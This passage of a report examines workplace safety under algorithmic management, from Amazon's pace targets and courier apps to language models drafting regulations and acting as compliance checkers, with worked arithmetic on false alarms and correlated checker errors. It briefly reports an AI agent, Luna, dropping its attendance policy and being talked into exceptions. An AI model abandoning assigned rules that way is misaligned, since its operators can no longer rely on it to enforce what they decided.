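The Soteria team later proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds between the shelves that robots bring. Amazon had another internal team, Core AI, review the data, and that team reached the opposite conclusion about speed. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some people were naturally slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty".

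Core AI acknowledged in its report that it couldn't follow individual workers over time. It therefore couldn't determine whether injured workers had already been slow or had slowed down because they were hurt. It also had data on how fast people worked but not on how fast the company expected them to work. The missing targets are a serious gap for a study of automated managers, because the target is the control action and the worker's speed is part of the response. A worker who picks 200 items an hour is in a different position with a target of 180 than with a target of 300.

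Amazon calls Project Soteria unsound and says the company never used it. It says that after six weeks of testimony, a Washington judge threw out the state's citations and ruled that the state had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous, a decision that survived an appeal. It also says its US recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries became faster. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, so they do not show what happens to injuries when people have to work faster.

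The Senate HELP Committee calculates that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare them with other large warehouses. Neither comparison can show whether targets, heavy parcels or something else caused the injuries.

According to the documents from 2020, the leaders rejected Soteria's first proposals because of lost productivity. The criticism of its methods came about two years later. This sequence suggests that the leaders' goal affected the decision more than their doubts about the data, although they may have had doubts they did not record. In either case, people decided what to do about the pace, and the software continued to enforce their decision.

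### Robots and two kinds of injury

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes research by Brad Greenwood, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran on robots in Amazon's warehouses. The researchers used yearly injury records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020, and classed an injury as severe if it made the worker miss days of work. Introducing robots was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

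Whether injuries rise overall depends on the mix. If a share s of injuries was severe before the robots came, the total afterwards is

0.6s + 1.77(1 − s)

times the original number. The total increases unless severe injuries made up more than about 66% of the original number. A manager who looked only at days lost would see an improvement even if many more people were getting hurt.

Simpler comparisons give different results. Engadget, a technology news site, reports an analysis by the investigative outlet Reveal, which found serious injuries 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others between 2016 and 2019. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, cites a similar gap of 54% for 2019, with 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at the robotic sites. If Amazon put robots in its busiest warehouses, some of the difference would come from the workload. Definitions may matter too. An injury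 that moves a worker to lighter duties without a missed day counts as non-severe in the study of 141 sites, but might count as serious in another study.

The faster pace is a plausible reason for the additional minor injuries. Workers in traditional warehouses had to grab and scan about 100 items an hour, compared with up to 400 at robotic sites, according to a summary of Reveal's findings in Carrier Management (2020), an insurance trade publication. When robots bring the shelves, workers avoid some dangerous tasks but repeat the same movements more often. One of Amazon's internal analyses found a strong correlation between productivity and injury at robotic warehouses, but a weak one or none at several other kinds of site.

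None of this evidence isolates the effect of the managing software. Robots change the physical task, the pace and the amount of repetition together, and the same company sets the targets at all the sites. The research on 141 warehouses is good evidence that an automated workplace can become safer by one measure and more dangerous by another, but it can't show what would happen if Amazon kept the robots and changed only the expected rates.

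### Couriers

The evidence on couriers includes even less information about the software. Human Rights Watch cites a 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden, which found that delivery riders in Germany averaged almost one traffic accident a year and that new riders averaged about five in their first year. The report gives no comparable figure for couriers who work without an app, or for other people who cycle as far in the same traffic.

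The two averages are also hard to reconcile. If both described the same group of riders in the same year, newcomers could be at most a fifth of the workforce, even if nobody else had any accidents. Newcomers may be that small a share, or the researchers may have calculated the two figures differently.

New and experienced riders both use an app, so the difference between them suggests that more than the app is involved. Newcomers may know fewer streets or take more risks, and riders who often crash may leave the job. The app could still contribute to the difference if it treats the two groups differently. Indian workers suspected that their apps favoured new joiners when handing out orders.

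French public research institutes and the charity Médecins du Monde surveyed more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux and published the results in March 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, the couriers worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. These figures don't measure accidents, but such conditions make it hard to isolate an algorithm's effect on safety. Couriers paid this little have reason to hurry and to keep riding when tired, whether software or a human dispatcher assigns their orders. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers would need to compare couriers with the same pay and workload, some taking orders from software and others from human dispatchers.

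### Automatic limits on fatigue

Software can also make work less tiring. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to shelves between shoulder and mid-thigh height, and that this reduced the cumulative load on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. The company's figures measure physical load, not injuries.

Amazon also considered a limit on repetition. An internal project called Elderwand calculated that workers picking items in robotic warehouses should make no more than 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, to protect their backs. The average was 2,398. The Senate HELP Committee repeats the project's estimate that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The limit would also reduce average picks by 19.1%, so the project seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. But the project also estimated that each additional 100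 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies a reduction of only 3% to 4%.

Under the proposal, a worker's screen would stop assigning items when the worker went too fast. Amazon ran a small preliminary trial, which the project's designers had intended mainly to test for disruption and considered too small to measure any effect on injuries. Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective, but a company witness testified that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. The trial could therefore show that this tool failed, but not whether picking fewer items prevents back injuries.

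An app for drivers could enforce a similar limit by logging them off after a set time, such as ten hours a day. A courier who works 63 hours over seven days averages nine hours a day and might never reach that limit, so the app would need a weekly limit as well. The designers must also decide whether waiting counts. Gig workers in several countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. If the app counted only time on a job, a driver who waited half the time could be at work for 20 hours before reaching the ten-hour limit.

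The timing of a log-off also affects safety, because a driver whose app stops offering trips two hours from home still has to drive back, tired and unpaid. If he needs more money, he may open a competitor's app, which has no record of the hours he has driven. A limit shared between companies would prevent this, though it would require them to exchange data about drivers. Any such limit works better if drivers can afford to stop when they reach it.

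### What carries over to language-model managers

The problems with feedback carry over most directly to language models, because they depend on what information reaches the manager and when. If an AI manager receives scans within seconds and injury reports after weeks, the delayed-feedback calculation applies whether the manager is a language model or a formula. A language model could also mistake an injured worker for a lazy one if it had only the worker's rate. And if its goal were to maximise speed at an accepted level of injury, a better model might bring injuries closer to that level.

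A language model that replaced the warehouse software would probably still pass some orders through human supervisors with their own targets. If the model's rules changed, those supervisors might find another way to discipline workers. An evaluation of only the model's instructions would miss this.

The Amazon evidence is less useful for predicting what goals a language model would choose, because people designed the comparison between workers, chose the penalties and rejected the proposals to slow down. If a company gave a language model the same goal, workers would probably face similar pressure, but the warehouse evidence can't show what a model would do with a vague instruction such as "run this site well".

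Warehouse software and language models can also fail in opposite ways. The software applies the same scoring rule every week, and a worker can't avoid a warning by offering an excuse. At Andon Market, Luna stopped applying its attendance policy and accepted excuses. A warehouse managed this way might have fewer unfair warnings about speed but more skipped safety checks. Studies of scoring systems provide almost no evidence of how often a language model would forget a rule or be persuaded to make an exception.

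Language models could, however, use information that older systems could not. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that they make it possible to consider colleagues' feedback and a team's mood along with the usual numbers. The paper is conceptual and does not test the idea. In a warehouse, a worker could write that her shoulder hurts, and the system could give her lighter work before she had an injury to record. But if the same system also decided who got warnings, she might not mention the pain, and the manager would again have only her work rate to go by.

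## Language models writing procedures, policies and regulations

Warehouse software and Andon Market's agent Luna give particular people orders for that day's work. A language model can also write the rules people work under, such as a plant's procedure for opening a pump or a national standard for pipelines. A rule is a stored command, based on its author's understanding of a hazard, that other people follow months or years later without being able to ask what the author had in mind.

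A procedure, policy or regulation that a language model drafts becomes a control action only when someone with the authority to adopt it does so, and from then on it works as a standing order.

### A picture of the hazard, fixed in text

Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant finds that a pump takes 20 minutes to drain. She writes a procedure in which technicians open the drain, wait 30 minutes and then open the pump. Her process model includes the solvent in the pump and the summer temperature when she timed the draining, but she leaves both out of the procedure. Three years later the plant switches to a thicker solvent that takes 50 minutes to drain. Technicians who follow the procedure exactly now open a pump that still holds a dangerous chemical.

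If the engineer were still giving the order in person, she could change it when she heard about the new solvent, but the written procedure stays the same until somebody connects the change of solvent with the 30-minute wait. If she had written down that the wait was to let the old solvent drain, a technician could much more easily see that it no longer applied.

The technicians might still be able to phone the engineer who wrote the procedure and ask why they chose 30 minutes. If a language model wrote it, the technicians can't recover the reason unless somebody saved the model's reasoning. The model could generate a plausible reason if asked, but this would be a new guess. It may have picked 30 minutes because that figure is common in other plants' procedures, and not for any reason specific to this pump.

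### Where errors enter a draft

Suppose the plant asks a language model to rewrite its pump procedure. The examples in the table are invented, but each step from hazard analysis to revision can introduce a new error.

| Step | Error that can enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Missing a danger specific to the site | The model does not know that a bend below the pump traps liquid |
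| Wording | Omitting a condition, or defining a term too narrowly | The old text required a longer wait in freezing weather, and the new text does not |
| Review | Correcting what is in the draft and overlooking what is absent | The reviewer fixes a wrong valve number but misses the lost winter rule |
| Approval | Treating a signature as proof of safety | The plant manager signs because the reviewer has signed |
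| Use | Applying the rule to a situation its author did not consider | A crew uses the procedure on a pump twice the size |
| Revision | Removing a step because nobody remembers its purpose | Someone asks the model to shorten the text, and it cuts a second pressure check |

Reviewers are more likely to catch an omitted condition if they compare the draft with a separate list of hazards. But if the same model wrote both the list and the draft, both may omit the same hazard, as the Milstar constant and its reference table shared an error.

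Bills that congressional staff write with AI can define terms too narrowly. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, which summarises reporting by Politico, describes drafts in which "state" covered only the 50 states, which would have excluded Washington, DC, and tribal nations from federal programmes. Every sentence in a safety rule could similarly look correct even if its definition of "vessel" left out temporary tanks.

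Losing the reasons for a rule does the most harm when somebody decides whether to keep it. In STPA's terms, repealing a rule while its hazard remains means stopping a control action too soon. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the US Treasury has a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts regulatory documents. It also describes a 2025 proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. A model that assesses a safety rule by its text alone may label it burdensome with no information about the accident that led to it.

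### The US Department of Transportation's plan

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. In January 2026 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that DOT planned to write regulations with its version of Gemini, Google's language model. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members.

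More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest. The presenter took a topic from the audience and entered some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. But one employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing.

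At a meeting in January, the U.S. Department of Transportation's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule with Gemini. He wanted a rule to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said "We're flooding the zone" and that the department did not need even a very good rule, only one that was "good enough."

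A 20-minute draft would leave almost the whole 30 days for checking, so a department that wrote the same number of rules as before could check each one more carefully. The danger comes from also producing many more drafts, as Zerzan's remark about flooding the zone suggests. In his remarks, he set speed and quantity as goals for the people below him. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* also lists AI-assisted rulemaking under innovation, as a way to give companies a faster and clearer path to market.

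Staff told ProPublica that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, the existing regulations and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to injuries and deaths. One employee thought the presenter expected staff to become proofreaders for the machine. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at DOT who left before the plan existed, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. DOT had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers, leaving fewer people who could notice what a draft omitted.

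It is uncertain how far the plan has gone. A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that DOT had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. As of early October 2026, no public report appears to identify this rule, confirm its publication or describe a court challenge to it. The agency could have published it without mentioning AI. Two of the administration's technology officials also doubted DOT's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

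In its AI policy of August 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate any AI results used in a final action document. The policy does not mention rulemaking by name or explain what validation involves. Under the policy, the department's systems delete prompts and outputs after seven days, but staff must move any official records to a proper archive.

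This could make it harder to find out later why a rule took the form it did. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, recommends that members of the public ask agencies for their prompts and outputs, and for an account of how staff checked them. On a 30-day deletion schedule, the prompts from the first three weeks would be gone before the draft reached the White House, unless somebody had classed them as records. Ascher adds that current law does not clearly require agencies to disclose every use of AI.

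### Public comments and the duty to give reasons

Before an American agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments from the public. These comments are feedback on a command that is not yet in force, so they can reveal a missing condition before the omission hurts anyone. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment.

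Sorting helps officials deal with a large number of comments, but the labels may leave out the most useful details. Suppose a railway engineer supports a new brake inspection rule but warns that the interval is too long for tank cars. The software could correctly label the comment as support, and an official who read only the totals would miss the warning.

The law also requires agencies to reach decisions through reasoning. Former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn actions that involved AI because agencies may be unable to explain how the AI reached its conclusions. When Lee's report appeared in August 2026, the officials were warning of this possibility rather than reporting a series of court losses.

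An agency that buys a commercial model may be unable to get an explanation from its maker. An article on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the standard rules for commercial purchases give agencies little power to demand training data or audit logs. The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, sees the same problem in the use of the AI tool SweetREX by the federal housing department and the consumer finance regulator. For safety, however, the training data would seldom explain why one rule lacks a winter condition. A saved prompt and a written reason for each clause would be more useful, and agencies can keep both without the company's help.

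### ChatGPT as a hazard analyst

A language model can also work on the hazard analysis that comes before drafting. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on STPA, using two systems that human experts had already analysed. The systems were a car's automatic emergency brake and an electricity network that adjusts customers' demand. The study focused on finding unsafe control actions and compared three ways of working.

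| Arrangement | What the experts did | Result compared with the published human analysis |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Named the system and the method | Found some new unsafe control actions but missed some of the experts' |
| Step by step | Gave instructions for each step without examining the answers | Found all of the experts' and some new ones |
| Step by step with feedback | Examined each answer and used it to frame the next question | Found all of the experts' and gave the best results overall |

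Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is inadequate without expert intervention, but that experts who work closely with it may outperform experts alone. The arrangement with feedback also took the most time and skill. No group of experts spent the same extra time without ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. ChatGPT may also have been trained on the human analyses, which were already published.

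Another experiment compared three prompts for each of 38 control actions in the electricity network: a plain question, a question with general advice on prompting, and an STPA-specific question built around the parts of an unsafe control action. The STPA-specific question raised the proportion of correct answers by about nine percentage points over the plain question and six over the general one. However, it produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions than the general question, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

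For someone about to write a safety rule, the longer list may be better even though it contains more mistakes, because a reviewer can cross out a false danger in a few minutes but may not notice a missing one. The counts don't show how many dangers ChatGPT and the experts both overlooked, because nobody has a complete list. Qi and colleagues used one version of ChatGPT from 2023, so their results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

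Their paper suggests a sensible division of work. Analysts can use a model to find well-known risks they have overlooked, and add risks that are new or peculiar to the site from their own knowledge. In the pump example, the model might list the slow draining of cold liquids, and a technician would know about the bend that traps liquid.

The tool that helps with the analysis can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists a change in the tool's guiding principles between runs as one hazard. Such a change could leave a plant with two pump procedures based on different assumptions. Neither study tested whether people who follow a model's finished procedures have fewer accidents.

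### Drafting time and reviewing time

The lawyers of the House Office of Legislative Counsel, who turn proposals from members of Congress into bills, already receive many AI drafts. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* relays a Politico report based on interviews with eight current and former officials. One person who had advised the office estimated that its lawyers spend more time fixing an AI-drafted bill than they would need to write one themselves, but nobody seems to have published measured times for the two methods.

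The office received 72% more requests in 2025 than in 2023, according to its head, Warren Burke, as reported by Gizmodo. With the same number of staff, that would cut the time available for each request by 42%. AI is probably not the only cause of the increase.

An AI draft saves time only if

d + r < h,

where d is the time needed to produce the draft, r is the time an expert needs to check and repair it, and h is the time she would need to write and check the rule herself. When d is 20 minutes, almost everything depends on r. Someone who produced a draft every 20 minutes would have 24 by the end of an eight-hour day. If each took three days to review, that one day of drafting would create 72 days of work for a reviewer.

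The value of r also depends on what the reviewer knows. An engineer who writes a procedure has to decide how long to wait in winter, and she learns about the pump by working it out. Politico's sources said similarly that congressional staff no longer have to learn an issue as deeply when AI writes the proposal. A reviewer who skips working out the rule may check it faster, but only because she checks less of it.

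The number of errors that reach people in finished rules is

N × e × (1 − c),

where N is the number of rules, e is the average number of errors in a draft and c is the fraction that reviewers catch. The table compares three invented agencies, each with five errors per draft.

| Use of AI | Rules per year (N) | Errors caught (c) | Errors left in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90% | 5 |
| Faster drafting to produce more rules | 30 | 70% | 45 |
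| Faster drafting to allow more checking | 10 | 95% | 2.5 |

The second agency has three times as many rules as the first but nine times as many errors, because its reviewers have less time for each rule. The third uses the same model and halves the number of errors. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and leaves out any benefit from the extra rules.

Better tools could make reviewing faster. The House office has developed the Comparative Print Suite, software that shows how a bill would change existing law. Engadget reports that it returns an error when it cannot work out where a change belongs. The lawyer then knows where to look, whereas a general chatbot might guess and leave her to find the mistake.

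### Slow rules and human mistakes

People also write bad rules, and they can take years to do so. The operators' start-up instructions at Shell Moerdijk and the 1979 well approval at Walkerton were both inadequate. Comparing AI drafts with careful, up-to-date human rules would therefore be unfair.

A small human error can also survive for years in an official text. According to the National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations*, a US appeals court issued a notice in 2024 reminding lawyers to check their filings for accuracy. The notice cited Rule 6, which covers bankruptcy appeals, apparently in place of Rule 46, which covers the discipline of lawyers. A law firm repeated the citation in its analysis, and another judge also referred to it. There is no evidence that AI caused the mistake, which was still on the court's website more than two years later.

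DOT's AI policy has a similar slip. The document is dated 26 August 2026 and signed by the transportation secretary, but its last clause gives the effective date as "JULY XX, 2026". An automatic check could easily have caught this one.

Delaying a good rule can allow injuries that it would have prevented, but faster drafting shortens only part of the process. If a rule takes two years and drafting takes three months of that, 21 months of analysis, consultation and argument would remain even if a model drafted the text instantly.

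Sometimes the main obstacle to a new rule is getting people to accept it, rather than wording it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal courts have stalled in writing rules on AI over the burden on lawyers and the definition of AI. Gemini could have drafted Ontario's missing rule on reporting unsafe water in 20 minutes, but a minister would still have had to be willing to adopt it.

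Language models may do more good by helping people examine the rules they already have. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state legislator, told the AI policy publication Transformer that she uses them for research, early drafting, and reviewing specific provisions of draft bills. An environment ministry could ask a model to compare every old well approval with the ministry's current guidelines and list the wells that lack the monitors the guidelines call for. Ontario's ministry never made this comparison.

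Mistakes in this kind of work would usually be less dangerous than mistakes in a new rule. If the model wrongly listed a safe well, an official would waste some time checking it. If the model missed a vulnerable well, it would be no worse protected than before, as long as officials did not take its absence from the list as proof that it was safe.

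## AI systems as compliance checkers

A language model that searches old well approvals for missing monitors is working as a compliance checker. A chemical plant could use an AI system in the same way during daily work, for example to check every permit to enter a tank before the worker climbs in. The checker would go through four steps:

1. It obtains evidence, such as the permit, the result of the air test and the time of the test.
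2. It interprets the rule. If the rule requires a "recent" test, the checker has to know whether last night's test counts.
3. It compares the evidence with the rule.
4. It passes the permit, blocks it or reports it to someone.

Each step can fail while the others work. Somebody may have entered the air test from a different tank. The checker may take "recent" to mean 24 hours when the safety engineer meant one hour. It may overlook a missing test, or report a dangerous permit to a supervisor who is on holiday.

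Blocking a permit can be unsafe, for example when the permit is for testing a relief valve. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* blocks more selectively. It does not email a report that contains unresolved errors, but engineers can always read the faulty version to repair it. They can also override the block if they give a reason, which the tool records.

### Checking documents and checking the work

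A checker that reads a permit can confirm that the permit records an air test, but not that anyone tested the air. If technicians learn that the checker only looks for a number in the right box, some may copy the previous day's number. The government inspectors at Shell Moerdijk mostly checked that the right documents existed. An AI system could read the documents of every plant in the country in a day and still have the same limitation.

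To check the work itself, the system needs evidence that people can't produce just by filling in a form, such as a reading sent directly from the gas meter. Someone also has to check the meter, because instruments can be wrong, as the level gauge was at Texas City.

The US Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963. SUBSAFE certifies work only on evidence from observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. Leveson explains that without this evidence, it makes no difference who did the work or how well they did it. For a weld, the shipyard must show that the individual welder has qualified in that procedure. It must also keep its measuring instruments calibrated.

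### The Milstar constant that nobody tested

In April 1999, a Milstar satellite was lost after several checks missed a mistyped constant in the rocket's steering data. The constant was entered as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476, so the software calculated that the rocket's upper stage was barely rolling when it was rolling badly. The stage tumbled, used up the fuel for its small steering engines and left the satellite in a useless orbit. The satellite cost about $800 million and its launcher another $433 million.

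The table draws on Leveson's analysis of the accident.

| Check | What people examined | Why they missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by the engineer who designed the constant | Two printed lists of constants | The lists used different number formats, and he overlooked a wrong exponent |
| Test in the manufacturer's laboratory | The flight software with the correct, designed constants | Staff did not know the laboratory could use the real flight data |
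| Test by an outside company | The flight software with default constants | Staff thought their simulation could not test the real constants properly |
| Sensor check on launch day | The motion sensors, with default constants | The sensors worked, and the check did not use the wrong constant |

Either of the two software tests would have found the error if it had used the real data. The laboratory had once been able to test with the real data, but it lost that knowledge during corporate mergers. Each group thought another was testing the real data. The engineer who inspected the lists did not know that a colleague had typed in the constant by hand, or that the tests would leave it out. Leveson suggests he might have taken more care if he had known.

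A week before the real rocket launched, engineers at Cape Canaveral saw a warning sign in its roll readings, which were much lower than they expected. One of them left a voicemail and sent an email, but colleagues in Denver decided that the new flight data explained the change and never asked for a printout of the readings.

Software could have compared the typed constant with the design report in seconds, but only if somebody had given it both documents and told it to compare them. A company that adds an AI checker should therefore record exactly what each check examines. The Milstar engineers could have seen from such a list that no test used the real steering data.

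### When most alarms are false

Suppose an AI checker examines 10,000 actions, 10 of which are unsafe. It catches 90% of the unsafe actions and flags 2% of the safe ones. On average, it catches nine unsafe actions, misses one, and raises about 200 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

bc / [bc + (1 − b)f],

where b is the share of actions that are unsafe (the base rate), c is the share of unsafe actions the checker catches and f is the share of safe actions it flags. The low base rate is the reason for the poor result. If the checker caught all ten unsafe actions, the share of real alarms would rise only to about 5%. If it flagged 0.1% of safe actions instead of 2%, nearly half its alarms would be real.

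At ten minutes each, the 209 alarms would take about 35 hours to investigate. Reviewers who find about 22 false alarms for every real one may also begin to dismiss alarms quickly. If they wrongly dismissed half of the real alarms, the checker and its reviewers together would stop only 45% of unsafe actions, even though the checker caught 90%.

A second checker helps only as far as it makes different mistakes. If both checkers miss a share m of unsafe actions, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

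m² + rm(1 − m).

Two checkers that each miss 10% of violations will both miss 1% of them if their errors are independent, but 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The two Milstar software tests were an extreme case of shared errors, because neither used the real constant.

The company must also decide whether one checker can raise an alarm alone or both must agree. The table gives the average results for the same 10,000 actions, with the same correlation for false alarms as for misses.

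| Arrangement | Unsafe actions missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1 | 200 | 4% |
| Either of two can raise an alarm, independent errors | 0.1 | 396 | 2% |
| Either of two can raise an alarm, correlation 0.5 | 0.55 | 298 | 3% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 1.9 | 4 | 67% |
| Both must agree, correlation 0.5 | 1.45 | 102 | 8% |

Requiring two checkers to agree before raising an alarm almost eliminates false alarms if their errors are independent, but only halves them if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. A company that buys two checkers should therefore test both on the same set of known safe and unsafe cases and count how often both get the same case wrong.

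Comparing the output of AI systems can be difficult when they write free text. An early version of the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reported complete disagreement between two models because they had used different names for the same controllers.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and did not use a language model, checked whether welfare recipients had reported all their earnings. The public inquiry into the scheme called it a "system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, and found it extremely rigid.

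A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme divided each total equally among the fortnights it covered and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the scheme asked the person to explain the difference and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

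Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and then receives benefits for 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. The scheme spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, and infers that she failed to report A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The annual total is right, but the average hides when she earned it, just as a company-wide average can hide one dangerous site. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the inquiry, wrote in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

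The scheme failed at the first two steps of the checker's loop. It lacked the fortnightly evidence it needed, and its method of calculating income did not follow the law. As a result, the comparison step could produce a false debt even when its arithmetic was correct.

*Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from the inquiry's report by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, explains that before Robodebt, compliance officers examined each file, spoke to the person and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the averaged figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they didn't reply, the scheme treated its estimate as correct, so a letter sent to an old address could lead to a debt.

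The low base rate of real overpayments probably made things worse. Officials had found 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years. For each of those years, officers had already reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies, and the inquiry thought these had probably yielded most of the money owed. The remaining files would then have contained a smaller share of real overpayments, so even a better checker would have raised many false alarms. A pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

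Managers measured the scheme's success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so a false debt counted as a success until somebody overturned it. A whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had already provided.

An outside check also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme met its legal requirements, but relied on documents and explanations that officials had selected. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers.

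The averaging continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. An expert who saw Robodebt's rule could have spotted the problem with dividing a year's income equally. A language model's reasoning is not written out as a short list of rules, so outsiders would have to rely more on testing its behavior.

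### Tests of language models as checkers

By some estimates, checking one AI system against the European Union's AI Act costs €7,500 and takes up to two and a half days of work. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could make the same judgements as legal experts. One model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, with uses such as gas delivery and emergency dispatch. Three legal experts scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. Ten language models then scored the same excerpts.

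Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model by most measures, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. o3 mini was much too lenient, scoring 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but made its scores less accurate in other ways.

The experts also disagreed, giving one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that agrees with the median may therefore be matching one side of a real legal dispute. A one-point difference can also matter a great deal if it separates a pass from a fail.

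The excerpts described fictional systems, so Marino and colleagues could test only how well the models judged documents. A real company might claim that a person reviews every decision when nobody does. A model that reads only the company's documentation could not detect the false claim.

An AI compliance checker may reach a correct verdict without relying on the rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They then kept each case the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from an unrelated area, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not". Across the five models, deleting the rule changed only about 5% of verdicts, reversing it changed 7%, and replacing it changed 8%.

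The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the proper rule, and their accuracy stayed within four percentage points of that without a rule. The fifth model, Llama Guard, was built to screen content for safety and adapted for the study to take other rules. It was right 51% of the time and labeled almost everything compliant.

Sadhu and colleagues attribute the result more to easy cases than to models neglecting rules in general. If a document describes a company selling medical records without permission, a model hardly needs the rule to recognise a violation. For each general-purpose model, the researchers found 94 to 187 cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in those cases the models followed the rule closely. All five models were older open ones that the researchers could run themselves, so newer models may do better.

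The risk is greatest for a company's own rules, which may differ from the norms a model learned in training. Suppose the plant that switched to a thicker solvent raises its waiting time before opening a pump from 30 minutes to 60. A checker that judges by what is usually acceptable might still pass a 40-minute wait. The plant could test for this by submitting the same permit under the old rule and the new one, which should change the verdict from pass to block.

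Both studies also used a far higher share of violations than most workplaces would have. Marino and colleagues steered two-thirds of their excerpts towards non-compliance, and in most areas Sadhu and colleagues used equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant cases. If a checker is right 91% of the time on safe and unsafe actions alike, 91% of its alarms are real when half the cases are violations, but only about 1% of its alarms are real when 10 in 10,000 cases are violations. A buyer who sees only the benchmark score could badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

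A safety regulator could use such a model to decide which plants to inspect first. If the model ranked a dangerous plant as low risk, inspectors would reach it late, but if the model could approve plants by itself, they might never inspect it. The US Department of Transportation's sorting of public comments is a safer use, because it directs officials' attention and doesn't approve anything. Neither study tested inspectors working with a model at a real site, so neither shows whether a regulator would find more hazards by using one.

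### Every case or a sample

A checker can direct human attention much better than chance even if most of its alarms are false. In the example of 10,000 actions, people who investigate all 209 alarms find nine unsafe actions on average, about 43 times as many as they would find with the same amount of work by auditing actions at random. A random audit of 209 actions would find about 0.2 unsafe actions on average, and there is an 81% chance that it would find none.

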